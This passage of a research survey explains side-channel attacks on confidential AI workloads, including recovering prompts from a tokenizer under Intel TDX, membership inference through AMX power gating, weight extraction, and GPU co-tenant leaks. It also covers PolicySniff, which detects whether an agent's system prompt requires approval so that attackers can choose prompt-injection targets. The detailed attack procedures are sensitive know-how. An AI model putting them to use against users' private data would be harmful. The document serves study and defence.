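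AMD published a firmware feature in May 2025 that can restrict page moves. Its Zen 5 processors also have an option that hides the ciphertext from the host, which would stop the older attacks too. The researchers could not enable this option on their Zen 5 machines because some necessary support was missing.

### What SNPeek found in real applications

Cryptographic keys are convenient targets because success is easy to define. Zhang and colleagues instead tested three kinds of software that companies run in TEEs to protect users' data. They measured how much better an attacker did than blind guessing. If two inputs are equally likely and the attacker identifies the right one with probability *q*, the normalised advantage is (*q* − 0.5) / 0.5, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for always being right.

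The first application looks up records without revealing to the server which record a user wants. Google's open-source Oak software used different pages and cache lines for different records, so an observer could tell the lookups apart. Two protected versions almost eliminated this leak, leaving an attacker who used only page faults with an advantage of 0.03 against either. One scanned the whole database for every request, and the other used Signal's oblivious RAM, which shuffles records to hide the one in use. When the attacker also observed the ciphertext, the advantage rose to 0.80 for the scan and 0.32 for the oblivious RAM, equivalent to guessing correctly 90% and 66% of the time. Signal designed its code for SGX, which does not leak ciphertext in the same way, so the result does not establish a flaw in Signal's own service.

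The researchers also examined software that finds common entries among many users' reports, such as new words for a phone keyboard. The software adds random noise to the published counts to protect individuals, but it ran an extra step whenever it received a previously unseen entry, and page faults revealed that step. In a simplified version of the program, an attacker who filled the system with 99 copies of one web address could tell with certainty whether the last user had submitted the same address.

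The third test involved a malicious program that an advertiser might submit to run on users' data inside a TEE. A software sandbox prevented the program from sending data out directly, so it signalled to the host through a covert channel, by changing its own memory. A 4-kilobyte page contains 256 encrypted blocks, one for each possible value of a byte. The program sent a byte by writing to the matching block, and the host could see which ciphertext had changed. This transferred 497 kilobits per second without errors. At that rate, a program with access to eight gigabytes of model weights could send them out in about 36 hours. A confidential AI service that runs tools supplied by outsiders could leak users' prompts in the same way.

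### TDX and SEV-SNP compared

| Signal | SEV-SNP | TDX |
|---|---|---|
| Page accesses | Visible | Visible through the block and unblock calls |
| Single instructions | SEV-Step works | Built-in defence, which researchers bypassed in 2024 and 2025 |
| Cache lines | Visible through Prime+Probe | Visible, including tests of an exact line |
| Performance counters | 228 kinds of event exposed; Zen 5 adds protection | Host's own counters reveal the effects of its probes |
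| Memory bandwidth | Visible on Zen 4 | Neela and colleagues did not test it, but Intel has similar monitors |
| Ciphertext | Visible unless the Zen 5 option hides it | Hidden |

TDX is designed to block more than AMD's equivalent. Its host cannot read ciphertext or edit the second-level page table, and must get past a countermeasure to single-step a VM. The difference is smaller in practice, because the TDX Module gives the host another way to trace pages, and the conflict between encryption keys lets the host test an exact cache line from any core. AMD's Zen 5 options would narrow the gap further, but neither they nor TDX hide page accesses or cache activity, the two signals that TDXRay combines.

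## Can a host recover prompts or training data from a confidential AI workload?

A malicious host can recover prompts from a confidential VM. Hornetz and colleagues used their tool TDXRay, which combines page blocking with a cache probe, to attack a tokenizer running under Intel TDX. They reconstructed more than half of 500 test questions word for word, although the VM processed each question only once. The evidence on training data is weaker. The attack in *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) determined with 81% accuracy whether an item was in a small model's training data, but the paper reports no such test inside a TEE.

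### Looking up "Hello" and "_World"

The attack on prompts targets llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models. Its tokenizer looks up tokens in a standard hash table, where a public hash function picks a bucket and the program follows that bucket's chain of entries to a match. An observer who knows where every entry is in memory and can see which ones the program visits can therefore tell which token it found.

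Hornetz and colleagues illustrate this with the pieces "Hello" and "_World", where the underscore stands for a space. "Hello" belongs to bucket 2,813, so the program visits the entry for "PAINT" and then the one for "Hello". "_World" belongs to bucket 3,642, where the program passes "_Gener" and "thereum" before it finds a match. The host sees only pages and cache lines:

| Text looked up | Visit | Cache lines touched (bytes from start of page) | Entries that fit |
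|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello" | 1 | 3,712 | "PAINT" (bucket 2,813) |
| "Hello" | 2 | 256 and 320 | "Hello" (bucket 2,813) or "fection" (bucket 1,712) |
| "_World" | 1 | 1,536 and 1,600 | "_Gener" (bucket 3,642) or "ledge" (bucket 5,214) |
| "_World" | 2 | 2,112 | "thereum" (bucket 3,642) |
| "_World" | 3 | 1,600 and 1,664 | "_World" (bucket 3,642) or "PE" (bucket 6,324) |

An entry can straddle two cache lines, so the same lines sometimes match two entries. The bucket usually identifies the right one, because a single lookup stays within one bucket. "PAINT" is in bucket 2,813, so the next entry in that lookup must be "Hello", not "fection". "thereum" rules out "PE" in the same way.

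If the program finds its match at the first entry, the host has no other visit to compare, so it picks the candidate closest to the start of the page, which is usually right.

The host also has to know where one lookup ends and the next begins. After every lookup, llama.cpp accesses a particular memory page that holds no vocabulary. TDXRay blocks access to that page, so the VM stops there each time and the host can check the cache before other work disturbs it.

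### Six hours of preparation

The host must first find the vocabulary in the VM's physical memory. It can analyse the program to learn how the entries are arranged in the program's own address space. The operating system scatters the 4-kilobyte pages across physical memory, but the order within each page stays the same. Finding one token on a page therefore reveals the location of every other token on it. Llama 3.2 has 128,256 tokens on 2,175 pages, so the host needs to find only 2,175 tokens, one per page.

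For each page, the attacker picks a token and submits three prompts as an ordinary customer:

1. The token, repeated about 10 times.
2. The same token, repeated about 20 times.
3. A token from a different page, repeated about 10 times.

The right page should get about twice as many visits during the second prompt as during the first, and none during the third. Typically three pages fit this pattern, and the order of the visits shows which one is right.

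Building the map took about ten seconds per page, or six hours in total, and nearly 4,000 prompts. The map stays valid until the program restarts. Hornetz and colleagues calculate that putting 50 tokens in each prompt would cut the number of prompts to roughly 120, so a service should not rely on noticing thousands of strange requests.

### From lookups to readable text

The raw list of lookups contains extra entries because the tokenizer tries many pieces it does not use. It joins neighbouring characters and pieces to build tokens, checking candidates against the vocabulary. For the prompt "Please reverse 'dlroW olleH'", it looks up fragments such as "le", "ea" and "rev". When a candidate is not in the vocabulary, the program reaches the end of the chain without a match, and the attacker wrongly records the last entry.

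llama.cpp finishes each stretch of text, such as a line, by looking up the chosen pieces in order. In the example, these are "Please", " reverse", " '", "dl", "ro", "W", " ol", "le", "H" and "'". Joined together, they give the attacker the whole prompt. In the first experiment, Hornetz and colleagues used GPT-5 nano, an outside language model, to separate this passage from the surrounding fragments.

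### 500 questions and 500 invented people

The researchers ran llama.cpp in a single-core confidential VM with 8 gigabytes of memory on a Xeon 6 processor. They assumed that the preparation had already succeeded. The 500 questions came from a public reading-comprehension dataset, and each score compares the original prompt *P* with the recovered text *P′*:

similarity = 1 − *d*(*P*, *P′*) / max(|*P*|, |*P′*|).

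Here *d* is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, and |*P*| is the length of *P*. Reading "Rosewood Ave." as "Rosewood Ave/" gets one of the 13 characters wrong, which gives a score of 92.3%.

The second experiment used 500 fictitious customer profiles with names, addresses, email addresses, US Social Security numbers and credit cards. A detail counted as stolen only if it appeared exactly in the attack's raw output, without cleanup by an outside model.

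| Result | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity, questions | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
| Questions with similarity below 50% | 26 | 14 |
| Average time to tokenize a question under attack | 62.1 ms | 346 ms |
| Profiles with full card number, expiry date and security code recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Profiles with Social Security number recovered | 90.8% | 99.8% |

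The profiles are the more convincing test because a language model cleaning up an English question may repair a damaged word by guessing, but nothing in the second experiment could fill in the missing digits of a card number. Addresses were harder to recover perfectly because longer strings leave more room for error. Many of the errors were trivial, such as a slash in place of a full stop. A user would also hardly notice the delay.

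These results come from a laboratory setup in which the victim was a dedicated program that accepted prompts over a network and ran on one core. A busy production server may tokenize several users' prompts at once on different cores, which would mix their lookups and make them harder to separate.

The attacker must also know the model's vocabulary, but not its weights. Companies that adapt a public model usually keep its vocabulary, so keeping the weights secret does not prevent the attack. A completely private vocabulary would stop the attack as published, but few services have one.

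Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) explain on the attack's website that TDXRay's four signals depend on Intel features. WhatsApp's Private Processing and the CPU side of Google's Private AI Compute use AMD's SEV-SNP, so the attack does not work on them unchanged. However, SNPeek traced pages and cache lines on SEV-SNP too, and an ordinary tokenizer makes the same revealing lookups on any processor. A data-oblivious tokenizer would close the leak in software. The researchers notified Intel, Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI in November 2025.

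### Would a GPU protect the prompt?

Hornetz and colleagues argue that moving the model to a GPU would not stop the attack, because tokenization usually stays on the CPU. They did not test this, since their experiments ran both tokenization and inference on the CPU. The argument is still sound, because the host obtains the prompt from the CPU's lookups before the GPU receives any token numbers. Encrypting the bus or the GPU's memory would therefore not prevent the leak.

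The reply may leak when the CPU converts its tokens back into text. For this step, llama.cpp uses an array in which the token number determines the position of the entry. Each entry takes 40 bytes, so eight entries fill exactly five 64-byte cache lines. If the array starts at the beginning of a line and the program reads a whole entry, the lines it touches identify the entry:

| Entry | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
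|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache lines touched | 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 2 | 2, 3 | 3 | 3, 4 | 4 |

The pattern then repeats with the next five lines. Hornetz and colleagues expect replies to be about as vulnerable as prompts, but they did not try to steal replies. Forough and colleagues list side-channel leakage from token-by-token generation as one of six open problems for confidential AI agents.

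### GATEBLEED and the matrix accelerator

Membership inference tries to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. For example, it could reveal whose scans a hospital used to train a model. Models tend to be more confident about records they were trained on, so attackers normally study the confidence scores that come with a model's answers. A service can withhold those scores, but GATEBLEED instead examines the processor's power management for signs of the model's confidence.

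Since the fourth-generation Xeon, Intel's server cores have included AMX, an accelerator that multiplies small matrices. When programs stop using AMX, the core cuts power to it in stages, a technique called power gating. Kalyanapu and colleagues found that one multiplication takes about 50 cycles when AMX is fully powered. After longer and longer idle periods, it takes about 600, 6,000, 9,000 and 20,000 cycles. These differences are much larger than those in a cache attack, where a miss might take a few hundred cycles.

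The attack works on models that do less computation for some inputs than for others. An early-exit model, for example, skips its remaining layers once its confidence score for an answer is high enough.

1. The attacker submits the record in question as an ordinary query.
2. The model processes it on a core that the attacker's program shares. If the model exits early, it stops using AMX sooner.
3. The attacker's program times an AMX multiplication of its own. A slow result means that AMX has lost power, so the model probably exited early and the record was more likely in its training data.

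Padding the short path with idle instructions does not help here, because they do not keep AMX powered. Such padding is a common defence against timing attacks, meant to make every query take equally long.

The attacker needs no special privileges, but must be able to submit queries and run code on the same core as the model. A malicious host can arrange both. A co-tenant cannot choose the core, and many clouds do not let customers share a core. The membership attack tests only records the attacker already has, so it does not reveal another user's prompt.

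Kalyanapu and colleagues tested the attack on a Xeon Gold 5420+ server. They could tell an early exit from a full run 99.72% of the time with a six-layer network that recognises handwritten digits. For membership inference, they used a 24-layer Transformer that could stop after layer 12. They identified 78% of the training records and wrongly flagged 16% of the other records as training data, for an accuracy of 81%.

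That accuracy is less useful when few of the tested records were used in training. Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 medical records, of which 100 were in the training data. At the published rates, the attack would flag 78 of those 100 and 1,584 of the other 9,900. Fewer than 5% of the flagged records would actually have been used in training.

The model's size also matters. In a 2026 article with the same title, Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues attribute the 81% result to a billion-parameter language model with two experts, but the dimensions in the 2025 paper imply a Transformer with about nine million weights, excluding word embeddings. The 2026 article calls the result an upper bound, and it would be unwise to assume similar accuracy for a commercial model.

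The evidence for TEEs is indirect. The researchers observed AMX's wake-up delay inside an SGX enclave and argue that isolation between virtual machines does not hide it either. This makes an attack on a TEE plausible, but they report membership tests only on an ordinary server. Intel confirmed the findings, and Lenovo released a firmware update in June 2024 that removes the deepest power states. According to the 2026 article, the membership attack still works after that update.

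A Spectre attack can also use the same delay to leak data over a network. Kalyanapu and colleagues leaked one bit every 15 seconds on a network with ordinary traffic. At that rate, leaking a 32-byte key would take 64 minutes. The victim's code would need to contain a Spectre gadget that leads to an AMX instruction.

### Which experts did the model use?

Many large language models use a mixture of experts. Some of their layers contain several alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. This saves computation, but the router's choice depends on the text.

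The sequence of expert choices can carry a lot of information. If a model has 32 layers and picks two of eight experts in each, there are 28 possible pairs per layer, so the choices for one token could carry up to 32 × log₂ 28 ≈ 154 bits. Identifying one of Llama 3.2's 128,256 tokens takes only about 17 bits. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) argues that an attacker who knows the choices can recover most of the text. The paper is mainly theoretical and does not explain how to observe the choices through a side channel.

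In *MoEcho* (2025), the attacker records how much work each expert in a mixture-of-experts model receives and the order in which the experts run. The attacker then uses models trained on earlier recordings to infer sensitive prompts, personal attributes or output tokens. In one end-to-end test, observing the experts through a CPU side channel reduced the attack's success rate by only 0.8% compared with seeing the choice of experts directly.

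GATEBLEED can identify experts too, but only if they differ in size. Kalyanapu and colleagues built a model with one 24-layer expert and one shorter expert. They identified the expert every time when the difference was at least eight layers, 82% of the time when it was four, and 46% when it was two, below the 50% expected from guessing. They based the design on Mixtral, a popular open model, but Mixtral's experts are all the same size, so the result is little evidence about Mixtral itself.

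For a confidential VM that runs its experts on the CPU, page faults may be a better signal than AMX. An expert in a large model takes up thousands of memory pages, and the host can see which pages the VM uses, so it should be able to tell equally large experts apart without fine cache measurements. If the experts run on a GPU, their weights are not in the memory that these page faults cover.

### Have attackers recovered model weights?

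Researchers have recovered exact weights from a small neural network in a TEE, and working substitutes for the weights of several larger ones. None of the side-channel attacks described here extracted the weights of a large language model.

Spielman, Oswald and colleagues obtained exact weights from an SGX enclave by counting instructions (*Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, 2025). Many neural networks use the exponential function, and common implementations of it take a shortcut when the result would be too large to store. In SGX's standard library, this happens for inputs above about 88.72. An attacker who single-steps the enclave can detect the shortcut from the instruction count.

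Suppose a network multiplies the attacker's input by a secret weight before it calculates the exponential. If the attacker tries different inputs and finds that the shortcut begins at 3.2164, the weight must be 88.72168 / 3.2164 ≈ 27.584. A real neuron adds several weighted inputs and a constant called a bias, so the attacker finds one such threshold for each unknown and solves the resulting equations.

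Spielman and colleagues used this to recover all 1,200 weights and biases in the first layer of a network that predicts insurance costs. About 20 queries per value, or 24,000 in total, brought the average error below 1%, although the worst error was more than 500 times the average. In a second, even smaller network, they recovered the first layer but only partial information about the second layer, because the attacker could not freely choose that layer's inputs.

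That limitation would be severe for a language model, which accepts tokens rather than arbitrary numbers. Even if every layer were accessible, a billion weights at 20 queries each would require 20 billion queries. The researchers argue that the technique could work on TDX and AMD's SEV, where others have demonstrated single-stepping, but they tested only SGX.

*HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) generated weights for substitute models instead of trying to recover the victims' exact weights. It recorded when writes to the same address on AMD's SEV produced the same ciphertext, and trained a neural network to turn this record into the substitute weights. The substitutes were 77–97% accurate on the victims' tasks, which included classifying photographs and chest X-rays. The attacker did not have to query the victim or know its structure.

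The method builds a separate substitute for each class when a model has more than two classes. Applied directly to Llama 3.2, which has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, it would need 128,256 substitutes. It also requires the host to see ciphertext, which TDX and an option on AMD's Zen 5 processors prevent.

A model's structure can also be valuable. Park, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *DNN Latency Sequencing*, single-stepped networks in SGX enclaves and measured how long each instruction took. They used these times to work out which functions had run, and then used the functions to work out the number, type and settings of the layers. Their accuracy was 93.6–97.3%, depending on the software library. Knowing the structure makes it easier to steal weights by other means, and it improves HyperTheft's accuracy.

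Language-model weights have leaked from designs that keep only part of the computation inside a TEE. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes an attack on systems that disguise data with random numbers before sending it to an unprotected processor. These systems reused secret random values, which let the attacker remove the disguise and calculate the weights. The attack exploits this cryptographic mistake and does not require measuring caches, page faults or timing.

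## What leaks between users who share a GPU?

A user who shares a GPU can often find out which model another user is running and sometimes how long its replies are. In a few cases, researchers have recovered the text itself. These attackers don't need the host's privileges. Most run ordinary programs and measure how long they take.

Large GPUs are expensive, so operators try to keep them busy by giving one to several customers or packing several into a server. The strictest way to divide a GPU is to partition its hardware with MIG. Other arrangements leave customers sharing more:

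| Arrangement | What the customers share | What a co-tenant can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Time slices, including virtual GPUs | Compute units and caches, in turns | How long a neighbour's turn lasted, and which cached entries it displaced |
| Concurrent processes under NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) | Compute units and caches, at the same time | How much a neighbour slows the co-tenant's own kernels |
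| Several GPUs in one server | Host memory, the PCIe bus and sometimes a direct link between GPUs | How long the co-tenant's own reads and transfers take |
| CPU and GPU on one chip or module | A cache, or the hardware that moves memory pages | Which cache lines disappear, or how long a page takes to move |

### From AES keys to model structure

Jiang, Fei and Kaeli recovered an AES key in 2016 by timing encryption on a GPU. *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* (2026) explains that a load takes longer when the threads in a warp, a group of 32 that NVIDIA GPUs run together, touch more cache lines. In AES code that uses lookup tables, the number of lines depends on the key. This relationship alone no longer reveals the key on current caches, but a later attack, Trident, recovered it by also using the time difference between L1 hits and misses.

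Other early attacks used performance counters. *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes how Naghibijouybari and colleagues used counters and a memory-management interface in 2018 to detect keystrokes, recognise websites and infer the number of neurons in a small network. NVIDIA then restricted the counters to privileged users.

In Leaky DNN (2020), Wei and colleagues got around this restriction by installing an older driver in the attacker's own VM. They used the counters to infer structural settings, but not weights, of three neural networks that another VM was training on the same GPU.

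*Spy in the GPU-box* (Dutta and colleagues, 2023) extended cache-contention attacks to servers with several GPUs. A program on one GPU can read memory on another through the link between them, and these reads go through the second GPU's L2 cache. The attacker can therefore use Prime+Probe on that cache without running anything on the victim's GPU.

### Time slices

By default, programs on an NVIDIA GPU take turns using the whole GPU, so two programs never compete for the same compute unit at once. But the length of each turn, or time slice, depends on the program's work, and Kim and colleagues found a way to measure it from another program sharing the GPU. A slice lasts at most about 2.1 milliseconds on the three GPUs they tested.

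1. The attacker launches a GPU kernel that runs an empty loop for 2.5 milliseconds. This is longer than one slice, so the GPU has to interrupt it.
2. The victim gets a turn before the attacker's kernel finishes.
3. The attacker reads the total elapsed time, which includes the victim's turn.
4. The attacker repeats this thousands of times to record how the victim's turns vary.

Switching between the programs adds about 0.2 milliseconds. If the total is 3.2 milliseconds, the victim's turn lasted 3.2 − 2.5 − 0.2 = 0.5 milliseconds.

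The researchers recorded these patterns while PyTorch trained 20 image-recognition models, then trained a classifier on the recordings. The classifier identified the victim's model with an average F1 score of 94.4%, even though half of the tests used training images absent from the recordings. It could only choose among those 20 models. When other programs also used the GPU, the score fell to about 86% if the attacker had recorded the models under the same amount of background work, and to as low as 50% otherwise.

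Virtual GPUs also take turns on the same hardware, and a victim's work can leave traces that last into the next customer's turn. *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks* (Jin, Guo and Zhang, 2026) used Prime+Probe on translation lookaside buffers (TLBs), which cache recent address translations.

The difficulty was getting enough memory to fill them. The largest TLB on NVIDIA's A10 has 256 sets of eight entries. With the 2-megabyte pages that NVIDIA's CUDA software normally provides, each entry covers 32 megabytes of addresses. To be able to fill any chosen set, an attacker would need

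32 MB × 8 × 256 = 64 GB,

but a virtual A10 typically comes with 4 to 12 gigabytes. The researchers obtained 64-kilobyte pages through a graphics interface instead. Each entry then covers only 1 megabyte, so the same calculation gives 2 gigabytes.

Jin and colleagues identified, with up to 91% accuracy, the web pages that a virtual-desktop user visited. They also detected hidden opponents in another user's video game. Neither test involved an AI model. NVIDIA decided that the leak was not a bug but said that newer GPUs would isolate translation lookaside buffers (TLBs) better.

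### Inferring whether an agent asks for approval

*PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) adapted the time-slice attack to infer whether an AI agent's system prompt tells it to ask for approval before consequential actions. An attacker could use this information to choose targets for prompt injection, in which malicious instructions hidden in a document or web page redirect the agent.

The server processes the system prompt before the attacker starts measuring, and keeps the results in the KV cache. The task text it processes next is the same in every setting, but the task's tokens draw on the cached instructions, so the instructions change which experts a mixture-of-experts model selects for those tokens. The software in the experiment ran each selected expert separately, so a different selection took a different amount of time.

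The researchers ran Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open language model, on an A100 GPU. In the main test, they identified the setting with 94.17% balanced accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. They could still identify it from the timing, with 88.82% balanced accuracy, on tasks where both settings led the agent to make the same decision.

The attacker had to know the model, both possible instructions, the exact task and the order of requests in advance. The victim handled one request at a time, and nobody else used that part of the GPU. The attack was also easy to notice because it raised the victim's median processing time from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds. When the attacker measured less often, the time rose to only 3.8 seconds, but accuracy dropped to 62.5%.

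Many production servers may be harder targets because vLLM, a widely used model server, can combine the experts' work into a fixed sequence of kernels. Fu and colleagues checked 360 decode steps and found the same pattern of 216 kernel launches in each. However, they did not check prefill, which is the phase their attack observes.

### Processes that run at the same time

Under MPS, CUDA programs run at the same time instead of taking turns. A co-tenant can no longer measure a neighbour's time slices, but its own kernels slow down when both programs need the same part of the GPU. *TEXAS* (Motta, 2026) describes two spy kernels for this setting, which use the GPU's texture and asynchronous pipelines. Contention is also the most common basis for GPU covert channels, according to *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks*, and customers can use it to deliberately slow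 down their neighbours.

MPS does not apply to graphics programs, which still take turns on the GPU with other programs. Kim and colleagues could therefore identify which of 200 websites Chrome was loading. Their accuracy was about 94% with MPS on and 92% with it off.

Even customers with separate compute units may share other parts of the chip. *Veiled Pathways*, by Miao and colleagues (2024), reports channels outside the compute units, including ones that use the video engines and changes in the memory's clock frequency.

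### LeftoverLocals read the data itself

Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security firm Trail of Bits disclosed the LeftoverLocals vulnerability in January 2024. Each compute unit in a GPU has a small, fast local memory where threads keep intermediate results. The affected GPUs did not clear this memory between programs, so an attacker could launch a kernel that copied out whatever the previous program had left, without measuring timing.

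Sorensen and Khlaaf tested this attack on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT while another user ran a seven-billion-parameter language model in llama.cpp. Each run of the attacker's kernel leaked about 5.5 megabytes, adding up to about 181 megabytes per query, which was enough to reconstruct the model's reply with high accuracy.

The flaw affected GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination, but the researchers did not find it on NVIDIA's. It is much easier to fix than a timing leak, because the driver or hardware only has to clear the local memory before another program uses it.

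### Several GPUs in one server

Giving each customer a whole GPU prevents attacks that depend on sharing its compute units, but the GPUs may still share connections such as NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) found that NVLink leaks information through both timing and performance counters.

When two programs in the same VM use the same link, each delays the other's transfers. A cooperating sender and receiver used these delays to communicate at just over 70 kilobits per second with an error rate of 4.78%. This timing channel did not work between VMs, because an attacker in one VM could not interfere with another VM's transfers.

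Zhang and colleagues spied across VMs by reading NVLink's performance counters, some of which include other customers' traffic. As in Leaky DNN, the attacker installed an older driver that did not restrict the counters, and the attack worked even if the victim's driver was up to date. On Google Cloud machines with V100 GPUs, the researchers identified which 3D character the victim was rendering with an F1 score above 88%. They tested only the first two generations of NVLink, so it is uncertain whether current AI servers leak the same way.

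GPUs in the same server share its main memory even without NVLink. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, November 2026) describes an attack that used this shared memory to spy on a language model running on another GPU. The attack targeted a model that was either too large for its GPU or set up to keep some of its data in main memory.

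A GPU can read and write host memory without the CPU copying the data. An input/output memory management unit (IOMMU) translates the addresses and caches recent translations. If the victim's GPU writes to many pages, the translations no longer fit in the cache, and the IOMMU has to read page tables from main memory. The attacker's GPU repeatedly reads its own buffer in host memory and times each read. The page-table reads caused by the victim compete with the attacker's reads and slow them down.

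The researchers tested this explanation with a program that wrote 4 gigabytes per second. The attacker's reads took about 80 nanoseconds longer when the program spread its writes over a large region than when it reused a small one. The difference disappeared when they turned address translation off and returned when they turned it back on. The delay also depended on the two GPUs sharing a memory controller. On another server, a victim on the same controller delayed the attacker's reads by 336 nanoseconds, compared with 0.3 nanoseconds for a victim on a different one.

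A language model keeps writing to host memory while it generates a reply, so the duration of the slowdown indicates the reply's length. The rank correlation between duration and length was 0.99 when the researchers fixed the reply lengths in advance, and between 0.71 and 0.80 when the model could end its replies naturally.

Even these figures exclude cases where the attacker could not tell where one request ended and the next began. For the three larger models, the attacker could separate requests for only six of nine victim processes. Requests that were simultaneous or one second or less apart merged. In sorting replies into short, medium and long, the length attack also did no better on most models than a simple measure of how busy the victim was.

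Some models refuse requests in a single sentence but answer others at length. The time such a model takes to respond can reveal a refusal, which means the user probably asked for something the model treats as harmful. Song and colleagues detected refusals with 95.5% balanced accuracy on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. The attack failed on Mistral-7B, which refused only two of 22 harmful requests.

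The most informative result for ordinary AI services is that vLLM leaked nothing measurable in any of four configurations with LMCache, an add-on that stores part of the KV cache in host memory. LMCache's writes come in short bursts, but the researchers estimate that the channel needs sustained writes above about 2 gigabytes per second. A cooperating program on the victim's GPU could produce such traffic deliberately, and the researchers used this method to send 20 bits per second, enough to transmit a 32-byte key in about 13 seconds.

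### When the CPU and GPU share a chip

On Apple's M1 chip, the CPU and GPU share the system-level cache, the last cache before main memory. In *SLAC* (August 2026), Xu, Roy and colleagues showed that an unprivileged program can use this cache to spy on language models running on the same machine's GPU.

A language model starts by looking up each token in its embedding table, which holds one row of numbers per token. In TinyLlama, a small open model, each row takes 4 kilobytes, or 32 of the M1's 128-byte cache lines. The attack uses Prime+Probe from the CPU to find which of the system-level cache's 4,096 sets a lookup used. CPU data reaches this cache only after it overflows the CPU's L2 cache, so the attacker has to fill the L2 first.

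To reduce noise, the researchers combined the sets into 128 groups for TinyLlama. Each token's row falls into one group, and the attack picked the right group about 99% of the time. But TinyLlama has 32,000 tokens, or 250 per group, so the group alone does not identify the token.

Xu and colleagues considered only the 3,000 most frequent tokens, which left about 23 candidates per group. They then used their own copy of the model to choose the candidate most likely to follow the text recovered so far, so an early mistake can cause later ones.

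The table gives results for TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and GPT-2 Medium (0.35 billion). An attacker with access to the GPU can fill the cache faster and with less noise.

| Recovered | CPU access only | CPU and GPU access |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive keyword in the prompt | 76.3–81.2% | 91.5–94.8% |
| Tokens of the reply | 70.5–85.3% | 75.7–88.9% |

The keyword figures are for identifying one name in each prompt, drawn from a known list of 1,000 diseases or 100 stock symbols, not for reading the whole prompt. The attack on replies recovered running text, but it too relied on a copy of the victim's model. The researchers expect the method to work on some related Apple chips, but the M3 manages GPU memory differently.

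NVIDIA's GH200 puts an Arm CPU and a Hopper GPU on one module. Its hardware counts how often the GPU accesses each region of CPU memory, and by default the driver moves the page to the GPU's own memory after 256 accesses. In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) timed these moves, which take longer while the driver is handling another user's requests. The timing attack worked even when the two users had separate MIG partitions.

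Researchers identified which of 20 language models another user of the same GPU was running, with an F1 score of 93.7%. Accuracy was 72% when they trained the classifier on one cloud provider's machine and tested it on another's. In a test with 20 prompts to a small Gemma model, they also estimated the combined length of prompt and reply to within 4.6 tokens on average.

These attacks rely heavily on signals from the start and end of the victim's work. The test across providers used the burst of activity when a model loads, and the length estimate used a tear-down pattern at the end of the reply. A production server usually loads its model once and keeps it running, so it may give the attacker far fewer signals. NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it did not consider the leak a security issue because the information was coarse.

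### From a model's identity to its text

The table ranks the results from the least to the most revealing about users' data.

| What leaked | Where | What the attacker needed |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the model | Time slices; page moves on the GH200 | Earlier recordings of every candidate model |
| Structure of the model | Leaky DNN | An old driver that exposes performance counters |
| Length of the text | Host memory; page moves on the GH200 | Calibration on the same model, and separate requests |
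| A refusal or an agent's setting | Host memory; time slices | A model whose timing differs between the two cases |
| A keyword from a list | Apple M1 | The list, and recordings of each keyword |
| The text of a reply | Apple M1; LeftoverLocals | A copy of the model on the M1; an unpatched GPU for LeftoverLocals |

Many services advertise which model they run, so a model's identity is often not secret. Knowing it can still help an attacker, because most attacks that recover text or its length assume the model is known. The length of a text reveals little on its own, but an attacker can use it to tell a one-line answer from a long explanation.

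None of the timing attacks described here recovered the text of prompts or replies from an NVIDIA server GPU. MoEcho inferred prompts and replies from GPU signals, but Fu and colleagues note that it used performance counters, which current drivers restrict by default. None of the attacks recovered a large language model's weights. The University of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* (2026) reports that cryptographic keys have leaked from GPU memory, but the attack used Rowhammer, which corrupts memory by disturbing its cells, rather than timing.

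### Are there Spectre or Meltdown attacks on GPUs?

None of the attacks described here makes a GPU leak data through transient execution. Kim and colleagues reviewed earlier GPU attacks, as did Song and colleagues, and neither review lists a Spectre-class or Meltdown-class attack on a GPU.

GPUs may need speculative execution less than CPUs do, because when one warp waits for memory, the GPU can switch to another instead of predicting what the first will do next. But the absence of a published transient-execution attack does not show that GPUs are immune. NVIDIA leaves much of its GPUs' internal behaviour undocumented, and the researchers cited here looked for contention and timing differences rather than the effects of cancelled instructions.

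The way GPUs handle page faults resembles the conditions behind several CPU attacks. If a GPU program loads from a page that is not in the GPU's memory, the load can fault, and the GPU repeats it after the driver has moved the page. On vulnerable CPUs, loads that faulted or had to be repeated briefly passed stale data to later instructions. None of these GPU studies tested whether this can also happen on a GPU.

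## Does partitioning a GPU stop the leaks?

Partitioning a GPU stops attacks that depend on evicting a neighbour's cache lines, but some information still crosses between the partitions. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature divides one chip into up to seven instances. On an H100 divided this way, researchers identified the language model in a neighbouring instance and counted the tokens in its replies, but did not recover the text.

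### What MIG separates

NVIDIA introduced MIG with the A100 in 2020. Each instance has its own compute units, L2 cache slices, memory controllers and memory channels. It also has its own ports on the crossbar, the on-chip network that connects the compute units to the L2 cache.

Prime+Probe can work on an undivided H100 because the attacker's and victim's cache lines compete for the same 16 places in an L2 set. Under MIG, each customer's data goes only into that customer's own L2 slices, so the attacker and victim never share a set. *Spy in the GPU-box* suggested MIG as a defence for this reason, although the older GPUs it attacked did not have it.

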